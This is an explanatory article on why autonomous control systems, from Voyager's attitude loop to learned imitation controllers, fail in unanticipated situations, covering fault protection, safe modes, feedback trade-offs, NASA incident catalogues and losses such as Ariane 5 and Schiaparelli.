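# Autonomous control systems in unexpected situations: why they fail and how they can be made robust

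## What is an autonomous control system, and when is a situation unexpected?

An autonomous control system senses the state of a machine or process, decides what to do, and acts without waiting for human commands. Control engineers call the machine or process the plant. It may be a spacecraft, a nuclear reactor, an aircraft or a chemical factory. Designers build the system around assumptions about how the plant responds to commands, which of its parts can break, and how its surroundings can affect it. The system can run for years with little attention while those assumptions hold, but if one fails, it can keep issuing commands that no longer suit the plant. The people who might correct it may be too far away to help or may learn of the problem too late.

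### The control loop

Voyager 1, a NASA probe that left Earth in 1977, can exchange signals with its operators only while its antenna points at Earth. A control loop keeps it pointed there. The plant is the body of the spacecraft, and small disturbances make its orientation, or attitude, drift. Sensors measure the directions of the Sun and stars. An onboard computer uses their readings and a model of how the spacecraft turns to calculate a state estimate, which is an estimate of the plant's current condition. The controller compares the estimated attitude with the desired one and chooses a correction, which the actuators, small thrusters, apply. The spacecraft turns, the sensors measure again and the cycle repeats. The hardware in the loop ages, and in 2024 engineers turned on old thrusters to keep the antenna pointed at Earth, AccuWeather reported.

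The controller works on the estimate, never on the true attitude. Write w for the wanted angle, e for the estimated angle and a for the actual one. The pointing error is then

w − a = (w − e) + (e − a)

The controller can calculate w − e, the gap between the wanted state and its estimate, and drive it to zero. It cannot calculate e − a, the gap between the estimate and reality, which NASA (2012) calls knowledge error in a draft handbook on fault management. If a sensor or model is bad, the controller's data can show perfect pointing while the antenna points at empty space.

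The loop can also keep working after much else has stopped. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026 the mission team found that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data. Antennas on Earth still received its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries the data. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, the carrier indicates that the attitude-control computer is still keeping the antenna pointed at Earth, so NASA suspects a separate computer that collects and formats the data. Engineers were still looking for the cause on 27 November, Tangermann reported in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026).

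### Delay and lost contact

Four days after the team noticed the silence, Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24, which is too slow for anyone to steer an antenna from Earth. In Strickland's *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (2025), project manager Suzy Dodd said that a greeting sent at eight on Monday morning gets its reply at about eight on Wednesday.

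The same arithmetic applies to faults. NASA's handbook defines time to criticality as the time a failure's effects take to irrevocably compromise one of the system's objectives. Engineers on the ground need one signal delay to learn of the fault, some hours or days to understand it, and a second signal delay to send a remedy. If the time to criticality is shorter than that sum, the response has to be on board already. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, the Saturn orbiter run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft pressurised its tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first reading of it got to Earth, because the signal took well over an hour to arrive.

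JPL has nonetheless kept such decisions on the ground wherever it could. *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of JPL's engineering practice, limits a spacecraft's automatic responses to faults that need action within two weeks or for which a response from the ground is infeasible or impractical. People diagnose the fault even when the response is automatic.

Distance is one reason for spacecraft to act on board. Another is that faults can occur at any time, including when a spacecraft is out of contact with its operators (Cancro, 2010, *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*). Some faults also cut the contact itself. In July 2023 a series of planned commands inadvertently turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, and the spacecraft could neither receive commands nor return data. Engineers sent a high-power command telling it to turn back, waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked,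 and regained full communications on 4 August (NASA, 2023). If the command had failed, JPL would have waited for the spacecraft to reset its orientation automatically. Regularly scheduled commands make it do this, and Scientific American reported that the next reset was due on 15 October.

### Planners, executives and fixed rules

A pointing loop holds a given direction. In a more elaborate system, further layers of software choose that direction. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual arrangement from LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, France. A planner at the top takes the objectives, such as "photograph this moon and send the pictures home", and decides which tasks to do and in what order. An executive below it breaks each task into elementary steps, such as turning towards Earth, warming up the transmitter and starting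 to send. It monitors the steps as they run, tries an alternative when one fails, and refers the problem back to the planner if no alternatives are left. The pointing loop sits in the functional layer at the bottom, next to the hardware, where calculations have to meet strict deadlines.

Engineers can build these layers in different ways. In fixed automation, they write the responses in advance, and the software matches conditions to responses. An onboard planner searches for a sequence of actions using a model of what each action does. It can produce a response that nobody wrote in advance, as the Remote Agent software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe did in 1999, but only from the actions and effects in its model. In a learned controller, training produces the rule for choosing actions, usually by setting the numerical weights of a neural network.

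The methods also differ in what a designer can guarantee about them. Lussier and colleagues note that many search and constraint-based planners are sound, meaning that their conclusions are true under the system's assumptions, and complete, meaning that they eventually reach any true conclusion. Neural networks usually offer neither guarantee. Providing these guarantees takes computing time, often so much that designers relax them to make the planner faster. Even a sound planner can produce a plan that fails on the actual system if its model of that system is false.

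Most autonomous control systems in service are fixed automation. Morgan writes that JPL's spacecraft respond to anomalies with preprogrammed instructions, and Cancro describes much the same at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which also builds NASA probes. An early APL rule compared one measurement with set limits and issued a command once the condition had held for a set number of checks. Lussier and colleagues would hesitate to call this autonomy, since they reserve the word for systems with functions such as planning or diagnosis. Cancro's broader definition, the ability to act independently of human control, includes it.

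Fixed rules can also be complex. The solar observatory ACE flew in 1997 with 64 rules, and the comet probe CONTOUR flew in 2002 with 259, some of which could switch others on and off. The Mercury orbiter MESSENGER had fewer rules, 208, but they averaged 10.2 terms each, compared with 2.4 for CONTOUR, and Cancro estimates that the whole set was about three and a half times as complex. A single rule was easy to read, but it was harder to see what all of them would do together, and testing took longer with each generation.

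### The design envelope and what lies outside it

The design envelope is the range of conditions, faults and disturbances that the designers allowed for. Some of its limits are physical, such as the temperatures a battery can survive, and others are design choices. Morgan reports that fault software at JPL has to assume that faults come one at a time, with no second fault before the response to the first has finished, and that any further alarms in the meantime are symptoms of the first. Under JPL's statement of practice, the software also generally doesn't have to cover design errors, operator errors or sabotage, so that its development stays manageable. Engineers know about these dangers but have decided to deal with them elsewhere or accept them. The commands that turned Voyager 2 away from Earth appear to be one of these excluded cases.

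A situation can therefore surprise the operators and still lie well inside the envelope. For example, a short circuit on a spacecraft's power supply is a foreseen fault. Nobody knows when it will happen, but the response is ready. When hardware detects that the voltage has stayed below a set value for a set time, it disconnects every non-essential load and starts a recovery routine that preserves the computer's critical memories.

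Suppose a heater sticks on while that recovery is still running. The designers had also planned a response to a stuck heater, but no one tested the two faults together. Software built on the assumption that faults occur one at a time would treat the rising temperature as a symptom of the short circuit. JPL asks for recovery from coincident faults, but only as a goal, and only when the faults and their response routines are independent of each other.

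Conditions that nobody modelled at all are even less expected. On 16 October 2024 the flight team told Voyager 1 to switch on a heater. The team believed the spacecraft had ample power for it, but the command tripped the fault protection system and the usual signal disappeared. NASA expected to need days or weeks to find the underlying cause. Engineers eventually picked up a much fainter signal from a transmitter that had been idle since 1981, and AccuWeather reported that they switched back to the normal one on 7 November. The team had been missing something about the spacecraft's actual condition. Nobody could tell at the time whether it was a new phenomenon or an unlucky combination of familiar ones. Engineers can often classify a surprise only after they have diagnosed it.

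The term "unanticipated situation" covers conditions that no one modelled and combinations of conditions for which no one designed a response. It does not cover a short circuit that occurs on its own.

### Faults, failures and the right specification

A fault is a defect in a part or in software, and a failure is the loss of the service the system should deliver. Lussier and colleagues place an error between them, which is a corrupted piece of the system's state that can cause a failure. A star sensor with a dead patch has a fault, which stays dormant until a star drifts onto the patch. The state estimate then contains an error. If that error makes the antenna swing away and the link drops, the system has failed. Fault tolerance means breaking this chain before a failure, for instance by comparing two sensors or returning to a state saved before the error.

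The paper's main distinction is between fault tolerance and robustness. Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre or a software fault. Robustness is correct service despite adverse conditions in an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of light that affects the sensors. Spare parts and error checks help against faults, while robustness depends more on combining different kinds of sensor, calculating explicitly with uncertainty, and making a new plan when the old one no longer fits. The paper acknowledges that the boundary blurs in practice, above all at the sensors. For example, stars can be missing from the data the controller receives because of either glare on a healthy star sensor or a defect inside it.

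Either property can be limited to situations inside the envelope. Lussier and colleagues distinguish tolerance of the adverse situations named in a specification from tolerance of unexpected situations outside it, which they call extra-tolerance. NASA's handbook defines fault tolerance only in the first sense, as the ability to keep performing a function despite a specified number of independent failure causes "of specified types". A spacecraft can meet that definition and still have no protection against a type of cause that was not specified.

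This is why engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. For example, a specification may require a system to disconnect all non-essential loads when the voltage drops. Engineers can verify this on a test bench by lowering the voltage and watching the switches. But if someone has listed a propellant heater as non-essential, the system passes the test and the fuel freezes in flight. Automated checking does not remove the problem. APL's engineers used a program that searches a model of the onboard rules for violations of the written requirements, but Cancro cautions that the contents of the model limit what such a search can find.

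### Safe states, and descents that have none

A safe state is a condition in which the plant can remain without further harm until help arrives. For a car, this may mean stopping on the hard shoulder. A reactor is harder to bring to a safe state. Its fuel gives off decay heat long after the chain reaction has stopped, so any safe state has to include cooling.

A spacecraft's version is safe mode. Morgan lists the usual steps: the software abandons the current sequence of commands, switches off non-essential equipment, turns the spacecraft so that it will neither overheat nor freeze, and changes to a low-gain antenna, whose broad beam needs less exact pointing. JPL wants the spacecraft to be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks. If the aims of safe mode conflict, the safety of the hardware comes first, then the ability to receive commands, then the ability to send data. If no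 commands arrive from Earth for a long time, a separate routine tries one way after another to restore reception. It repeats until a command gets through, whereas JPL's designers make other fault responses stop after their last step so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever.

Safe mode matters in unanticipated situations because it does not depend on a diagnosis. NASA's handbook describes safing, the entry into safe mode, as a change of goal in which the spacecraft gives up some objectives to preserve itself. The design should work for any identifiable condition, such as loss of power or loss of attitude, even when engineers cannot think of a fault that would cause it. Safing therefore covers far more situations than a list of known faults. However, a monitor must still detect that something is wrong, and the fault that triggered safing must not also have disabled what safing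 relies on. The handbook calls for explicit assurance that the design meets the second condition.

A descending lander cannot switch off its equipment and wait, because it would hit the ground. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA report, counts parachute deployment and engine cutoff during descent among the events that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals, and warns that irreversible steps are especially consequential. For such events, NASA's handbook usually requires a fail-operational response, which keeps the function going, rather than a fail-safe one. JPL's rules reverse the usual priorities and put completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety until it is over. Engineers may even disable some fault monitors during the event, because a false alarm could do more damage than the fault the monitor was meant to catch.

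Protection then requires a backup way to descend. NASA's software engineering handbook cites the Soyuz capsule, which can make a ballistic re-entry if its primary attitude control fails and carries a backup parachute for the landing.

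## Why do unexpected situations defeat controllers?

A lander cannot pause its descent to wait for help, so its safety depends on what its designers assumed about the way down. Control engineers express such assumptions as a model of the plant, which advances in short time steps:

next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

For the lander, the state is its altitude, speed and tilt. The action is the thrust of its engines, and the disturbance is anything else that pushes on it, such as a gust of wind. The function f gives the state one step later. Engineers can derive a guarantee from this model, for example that the lander will never touch down faster than two metres per second.

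The guarantee holds only if the disturbances stay within an assumed set (say, gusts of up to 20 metres per second), the real lander responds as f predicts, and the state estimate is accurate enough. Under these conditions, a proof can cover endless combinations of gusts and altitudes that nobody has tried. If any condition fails, the lander may still land safely, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

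### Routes to failure

A disturbance outside the assumed set can require more force than the actuators can supply. Take a plant whose deviation x grows by itself at a rate p, while the controller pushes back with a force u that cannot exceed U:

rate of change of x = p·x − u

Once x exceeds U/p, the deviation keeps growing even at full force, and no controller can bring it back. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) gives a simulated example from the X-29, a research aircraft that no pilot could have flown for long without automatic control. The simulated aircraft followed small commands. Larger commands made its control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and when the commands were made only slightly larger still, the aircraft diverged.

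The model f can be wrong from the start or become wrong when a part breaks. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study of 55 incidents, lists several cases of bad models. The Gemini 3 capsule landed 84 km short in 1965 because of an incorrect estimate of its lift. In 2001, inaccurate analytical models led to the loss of the X-43A research aircraft and its launch vehicle.

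If its state estimate is wrong, a controller may respond correctly to a state that the plant is not in. In 2008, spikes in sensor data made the flight control computers of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitch the aircraft down, seriously injuring 12 people. A single unexpected event can also break several of the conditions a controller relies on. For example, ice can change how a wing produces lift and also block the airspeed sensor.

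Timing is a separate problem, because the equation treats each action as following directly from a state. On a real computer several processes run at once, and the result can depend on which one reaches shared memory first. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and testers try only some of them. Processes that are each correct can still fail when they run together. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, could deliver a lethal dose depending on how fast the operator entered data, and four people died between 1985 and 1987. In 1997 images from the Mars Pathfinder probe stalled because of priority inversion, in which an urgent process waits for a less urgent one. The deadlock that stopped Remote Agent in 1999 was also a timing fault.

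A fault response can also do harm, because it is safe only in the situations that its designers considered. Restarting a spacecraft's computer does little harm during a long cruise, but Prokop attributes the loss of the Beresheet lunar lander in 2019 to restarts that shut down its engine during the descent. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, the software responded to faulty sensor input in a way that nobody had anticipated, and 346 people died.

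### How a filter can discard a correct reading

A sensible protection can keep a state estimate wrong, as an invented example shows. A lander estimates its altitude with a filter, which is software that predicts the altitude from the previous estimate and the measured acceleration, then corrects the prediction with a radar reading. The filter predicts 1,000 m with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 50 m, but the radar correctly reads 4,000 m.

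The gap is 3,000 m, or 60 standard deviations. To guard against bad sensors, the designers set the filter to ignore any reading more than five standard deviations (250 m) from the prediction. The filter therefore discards the reading as a sensor fault and keeps its estimate of 1,000 m.

The rule is reasonable if the model behind the prediction is right. Suppose one radar reading in a thousand is false. If the prediction's errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an error of 60 standard deviations is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰, so a sensor fault seems far more likely. But the figure of 50 m comes from the same model as the prediction, so it leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Had the designers allowed a one in ten thousand chance that the prediction was badly wrong, a sensor fault would have been only about ten times as likely as a bad prediction, and a second sensor could have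 shown which was wrong.

The error does not correct itself. If the lander falls at 100 m per second, the radar reads 3,900 m one second later and the filter predicts 900 m. The gap is still 3,000 m, so the filter discards that reading too. The filter's standard deviation grows while it accepts no readings. If it grows by 10 m per second, it takes 55 seconds to reach 600 m, when the radar readings would pass the test, but the estimated altitude reaches zero after ten seconds. The controller then shuts down the engines as if the lander were on the ground, while it is still 3,000 m up.

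Without the rule, the lander would act on false readings from a broken radar. When one prediction and one reading disagree, no threshold can show which is wrong. Designers need other evidence, such as an independent sensor or a check on whether the rejected readings change as a falling lander's should. The working radar in the example would pass that check, but a radar stuck at 4,000 m would not. Prokop lists a real loss of roughly this kind, the Hakuto-R lunar lander, whose software rejected its altitude data during its descent in 2023.

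### The trade-off in feedback

Feedback has a cost even when every assumption holds. Disturbances come at different frequencies: sunlight pushes slowly on a spacecraft, while a spinning wheel can shake it many times a second. Engineers describe what feedback does at each frequency with the sensitivity function

S = 1/(1 + L)

where L is the combined response of controller and plant. If the size of S, written |S|, is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback cuts the effect of a disturbance there to a tenth. If it is 2, feedback doubles the effect. Amplification occurs because a correction takes time. At some frequencies the disturbance has already reversed by the time the correction arrives, so both push the same way.

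In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published a result that ties the frequencies together. For a stable plant and controller,

∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = 0

where ω is the frequency and S(jω) is the sensitivity at that frequency. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas cancel. For example, cutting disturbances to a tenth over a band one radian per second wide contributes −2.3 to the integral. Doubling them over a band 3.3 radians per second wide would balance it. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the curve down in one place makes it rise in another.

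*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions under which the integral equals zero. The system must be linear, so that twice the disturbance has twice the effect, and its properties must not change with time. The closed loop must be stable. L must have no unstable modes and at least two more poles than zeros, so that it falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. If L has unstable modes that grow at rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the integral equals π(p₁ + p₂ + …) instead, so amplification outweighs reduction whatever controller is used.

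Real hardware responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all of the amplification has to fit below that frequency, so a designer cannot make it harmless by spreading it thinly over all the higher frequencies, as the integral alone would allow. This is why people can balance a long stick on one hand but not a very short one. A stick of length ℓ topples at a rate of √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and a person can control it up to about two cycles per second. If the sensitivity is the same at every frequency up to that limit, the integral gives a value of about 2.2 for a one-metre stick and about 12 for a ten-centimetre one. The sensitivity for the shorter stick is so high that even a slight imperfection in the person's movements makes it fall.

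The X-29 had the same difficulty. Its unstable mode could grow at a rate of 6 per second, the bending of its fuselage and the sampling rate of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good control up to 3. For the shape of sensitivity curve that Stein considers, the lowest possible peak s follows from the integral:

ln s = (6π + 3)/40 ≈ 0.55, so s ≈ 1.7

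Stein's own figure is about 1.75, which was too high for the standard military stability margins. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption. The teams discovered the limit late because their automated design methods hid it.

Stable spacecraft face a milder version of the trade-off. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared controllers for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite by changing speed. Raising the controller's bandwidth from 50% to 150% of the nominal design helped the satellite resist slow disturbances, but the peak of |S| rose from 1.34 to 3.29, and the fastest controller did appreciably worse between one and two radians per second. An engineer who expects only slow disturbances might accept this, but the controller would amplify any unforeseen vibration in that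 range.

However, Bode's integral does not fix a system's total robustness. It describes one linear loop and does not cover jammed valves or false altitude readings. Amplification does little harm at frequencies where no disturbance occurs, and stiffer structures or faster actuators can widen the available bandwidth. The areas of reduction and amplification also need not cancel when the integral's conditions fail. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example of the loop L = (s + 1)/s², which has only one more pole than zeros. Its Bode integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) describes a controller with time delays, which falls outside the usual assumptions. It suppresses nearly periodic disturbances over a wider band without the usual amplification at other frequencies. With one of its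 settings, the sensitivity still falls at some frequencies and rises at others, but never above 1.

### Designs tuned to expected disturbances

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use an idealised forest to illustrate a broader argument about engineered and biological systems. Trees stand on some squares of a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely to land and leaves squares empty as firebreaks to maximise the yield, the average density of trees that survive a spark.

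If trees stand at random, the yield falls once the forest passes a critical density, because most trees then belong to one connected cluster. With well-placed firebreaks, the forest can be much denser and the yield can exceed 0.9. The best design concentrates the firebreaks where sparks are common. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the best size for each patch of trees in a continuous version of the model. On a flat surface, this size is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local density of sparks, so the best patches are 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer.

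This is efficient only while sparks land where the designer expects. Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks start to land evenly on a forest designed for an uneven pattern, large fires become more frequent than small ones. A single misplaced tree can also let a fire cross a firebreak, whereas one extra tree makes little difference to a random forest. They conclude that optimisation makes systems robust to the uncertainties their designers planned for but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. Their real-world examples include the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket and cascading failures in power grids. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* presents this as a feature of many complex systems, and *Complexity and robustness* (2002) goes further, calling such internal structure and fragility "inevitably intertwined".

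The forest model does not support so strong a claim. Carlson and Doyle stress that it does not realistically represent any specific system, and they note that a designer can protect against flaws or several simultaneous sparks by giving up some yield. The remaining fragility therefore depends partly on what the designer chooses to maximise.

Newman and colleagues object that maximising the average yield leads to occasional disastrous fires even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks land as expected, because the average gives no extra weight to a total loss. They replaced it with a measure that penalises large losses more heavily. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger penalty, and fires that burned the whole forest disappeared. The result suggests that designers may be able to avoid the worst fragility with little loss of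 yield, although Newman and colleagues accept that the loss could be larger in other models. They conjecture that smaller patches would also help against design flaws and changed spark patterns.

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, accept that giving large losses more weight can cut off the largest events, but they still regard the combination of robustness and fragility as the essence of such systems. The forest model is best read as a warning about where controller designers spend their effort. A spacecraft with a detailed response to each of a hundred listed faults may have no response to a fault that isn't on the list. But it can often fall back on safe mode, which has no equivalent in the forest model.

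### Learned controllers and compounding errors

A learned controller also depends on assumptions, but its designers may never have written them down. Training adjusts the controller to do well on a set of examples, and a low error rate on those examples is evidence only of how well it will handle similar inputs. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. The environment can cause it, as when a camera-guided aircraft trained in clear weather flies into fog, and so can the controller's own actions.

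A controller trained by imitation can get into unfamiliar situations through its own small mistakes. Suppose a network learns to taxi an aircraft from recordings of an expert pilot. The pilot stays near the centre of the runway, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the network makes a small mistake, the aircraft moves slightly to one side, where the network has had less training and is more likely to make another mistake, which moves the aircraft further off. Standard supervised learning assumes that the inputs in use are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this is false when a controller's actions influence its later inputs. They show that errors can compound, and their bound on how much worse the controller performs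 than the expert grows with the square of the length of the task.

Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step on the expert's own path, and T the number of steps. If a mistake had no effect on later inputs, the average number of mistakes would be εT. With compounding, the bound is εT². For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps:

without compounding: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes

with compounding, at most: 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes

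The figure of 10 is a worst case. Even a controller that got every step wrong after its first mistake would average only about five wrong steps per run. About 90% of its runs would contain no mistakes, and in the rest it would get about half of the steps wrong on average. In practice, an aircraft that tends to straighten out by itself may keep the average close to 0.1. The extreme case shows why testing the network on the pilot's recordings can mislead. The test would measure an error rate of one in a thousand but not what happens after an error.

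*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert in the states it visits. If the learner knows how the plant responds to each action and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, a different algorithm reduces the growth from T² to T^1.5. Over 100 steps, that reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000. Ross and Bagnell propose two methods that train the controller over several episodes of interaction, so it can learn from the situations its own mistakes create.

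### What incident catalogues show

Prokop's study provides some evidence of how often such problems arise. Two NASA teams worked over two years to collect 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which automation behaved unexpectedly and different software might have changed the outcome. Of these, 31 involved spacecraft, eight involved launch vehicles, eight involved aircraft, and the rest involved missiles, medical devices and commercial systems. The software was not necessarily the root cause, and Prokop notes that in every case one could argue that it did exactly what its programmers had written.

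The categories below overlap, and several depend on the raters' judgement.

| Category | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unexpected output | 47 | 85% |
| No output, or a significant lag | 8 | 15% |
| Extra code could have averted the problem | 22 | 40% |
| Programming or computer science error | 10 | 18% |
| Not reasonably knowable in advance | 9 | 16% |
| A restart would have cleared the problem | 4 | 7% |

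Silence is easier to detect than wrong output. A watchdog timer monitors a regular signal from the computer and can order a restart if the signal stops, but wrong commands may still arrive on time and in the correct format. Prokop judged that a restart would have helped in three of the eight silent cases and in only one of the 47 with wrong output.

Prokop also traced where each error entered the software. The code or its logic accounted for 58% of cases, stored data such as configuration settings for 16%, unexpected sensor input for 15%, and operator commands for 11%. None came from a compiler, an operating system or a programming language.

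Missing code is the category closest to unanticipated situations. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. A requirement to allow for the crossing would have been easy to write if someone had thought of it. Prokop suggests that a test resembling the actual flight might have been a better way to find the error. She also cites an earlier study by Lutz, which found that safety-related software errors arise most often from requirements.

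The nine incidents that Prokop judged not reasonably knowable involved five aircraft types, three launch vehicles and one returning capsule. Five concerned how the vehicle moved or responded, including an unanticipated oscillation on the Delta III rocket. Three concerned faulty or missing sensor input, and the last was the crash of a Tu-204 airliner in unanticipated landing circumstances. None was a timing fault or an operator's mistaken command. The pattern is suggestive at most, because there are only nine cases and the label is subjective, but it fits the view that false models and false estimates are especially hard to foresee.

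The percentages are not probabilities of failure, because the teams included only incidents for which they found credible documents, and nobody counted the flights on which software handled a surprise well. Silent failures may also be under-represented, since a crash that a restart fixes within seconds is seldom well documented. Earlier in the work, NASA (2022) studied 42 incidents but presented results only for the 24 from open sources.

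The results also changed as the sample grew. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) covered 47 incidents and attributed 30% of them, or about 14, to missing code. The larger study attributes 22 to missing code. If it only added eight incidents to the original sample, either all eight involved missing code or the raters revised some earlier judgements. The share with wrong output was more stable, at 87% in the smaller sample and 85% in the larger one. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* reviews quantitative studies too, but argues that understanding accidents also requires qualitative work, and re-examines selected failures in their technical context.

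NASA's software team has nevertheless started to use the findings. It now puts more emphasis on tests outside normal conditions and on tests with real hardware in the loop. It also advises designers to look for wrong output as well as crashes, and to rely less on restarting the computer.

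## What has failed in spacecraft, and what did it cost?

Prokop's catalogue gives each incident a few lines. Inquiries into individual losses give much more detail, because the investigators had flight data and design documents and could question the engineers. In each of seven failures between 1996 and 2025, involving a rocket, an orbiting observatory and five landers, the vehicle acted, or probably acted, on a wrong or missing estimate of its motion or position.

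### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

Ariane 5, a new European rocket, measured its attitude and velocity with almost the same unit as its predecessor, Ariane 4. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the unit's software included a function that aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team resume a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5. Lions presumes that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

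The function calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The designers knew that seven variables could cause an error in such conversions. They protected four of them but left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and reasoned that these three either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. Their reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

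On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds into the rocket's first flight, the number became too large to convert. The specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, which a backup unit can cover. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier.

The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that did not exist. This tilted the rocket more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel. The boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system blew up the rocket at an altitude of about 4 km. It was carrying Cluster, a set of four science satellites.

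Lions considers this account established "beyond reasonable doubt". Engineers found both units in the debris, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation. A ground test could have produced the same failure before the flight, but no one tested the unit against the Ariane 5 trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's requirements. The simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit. The board accepted that the engineers had valid technical reasons for this, such as the limited precision of artificial test signals, but thought a less precise test of the real unit would have been better.

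### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander used rocket engines for the last part of its descent and sensors in its legs to detect the ground and stop the engines. The legs unfolded high above the surface, and the jolt could make the sensors give a brief false signal. The software stored that signal and had no instruction to discard it. In effect, its designers had assumed that the sensors would signal only a real touchdown.

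NASA lost contact with the lander in December 1999. Most likely, the software began to act on touchdown signals when the lander was about 40 metres up, found the stored one and shut down the engines. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* gives the impact speed as about 50 miles (80 km) per hour.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction from the design and from ground tests. The Los Angeles Times reported, based on an outside panel's findings, that the software flaw was "almost certainly" the cause. JPL's own review board was less certain. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists premature engine shutdown as one of several failure modes that the board judged plausible, which also included a loss of control and surface conditions beyond what the lander could handle. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code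 doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) lists missing code and inadequate software testing among the problems that helped to doom the mission, and both were real defects whether or not they caused the crash.

### Schiaparelli, 2016

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli lander to demonstrate a Mars landing before a larger mission. Its gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and software added up these measurements to calculate which way it was facing. Above a certain rate, the gyroscope unit could not measure the turn and raised a saturation flag instead. The designers did not expect the lander to turn that fast and made no plans for it. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a shortened version of the inquiry board's report, adds that the designers believed the flag would last for 15 milliseconds, but nobody had checked this.

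On 19 October 2016 the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound. The lander swung beneath it fast enough to saturate the unit, and the flag stayed up much longer than expected. During that time the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was actually swinging back and forth. At 150 degrees per second, for example, this assumption would add an error of about two degrees over 15 milliseconds, but 165 degrees over 1.1 seconds. The error in flight was about 165 degrees, so the software estimated that the lander was nearly upside down when it was hanging almost steadily under its parachute.

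The error did no harm until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to an altitude:

altitude = distance × cos(tilt)

For a distance of 4 km and a tilt of 165 degrees, the calculated altitude is −3.9 km, well below the surface. A consistency check between the radar and the motion sensors failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, but they also knew that the lander could not land without radar, so after five seconds the software used the radar data anyway. It never checked whether the attitude estimate was wrong, and it had no rule against a negative altitude.

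The controller then released the parachute and started the thrusters. The rule for switching them off used the lander's energy per kilogram, gh + v²/2, where g is Martian gravity, h the altitude and v the speed. At the estimated altitude of −3.9 km, the first term is about −14,000 joules, while a speed of 100 metres per second adds only 5,000. The total was far below the threshold, so the thrusters stopped after three seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned duration as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

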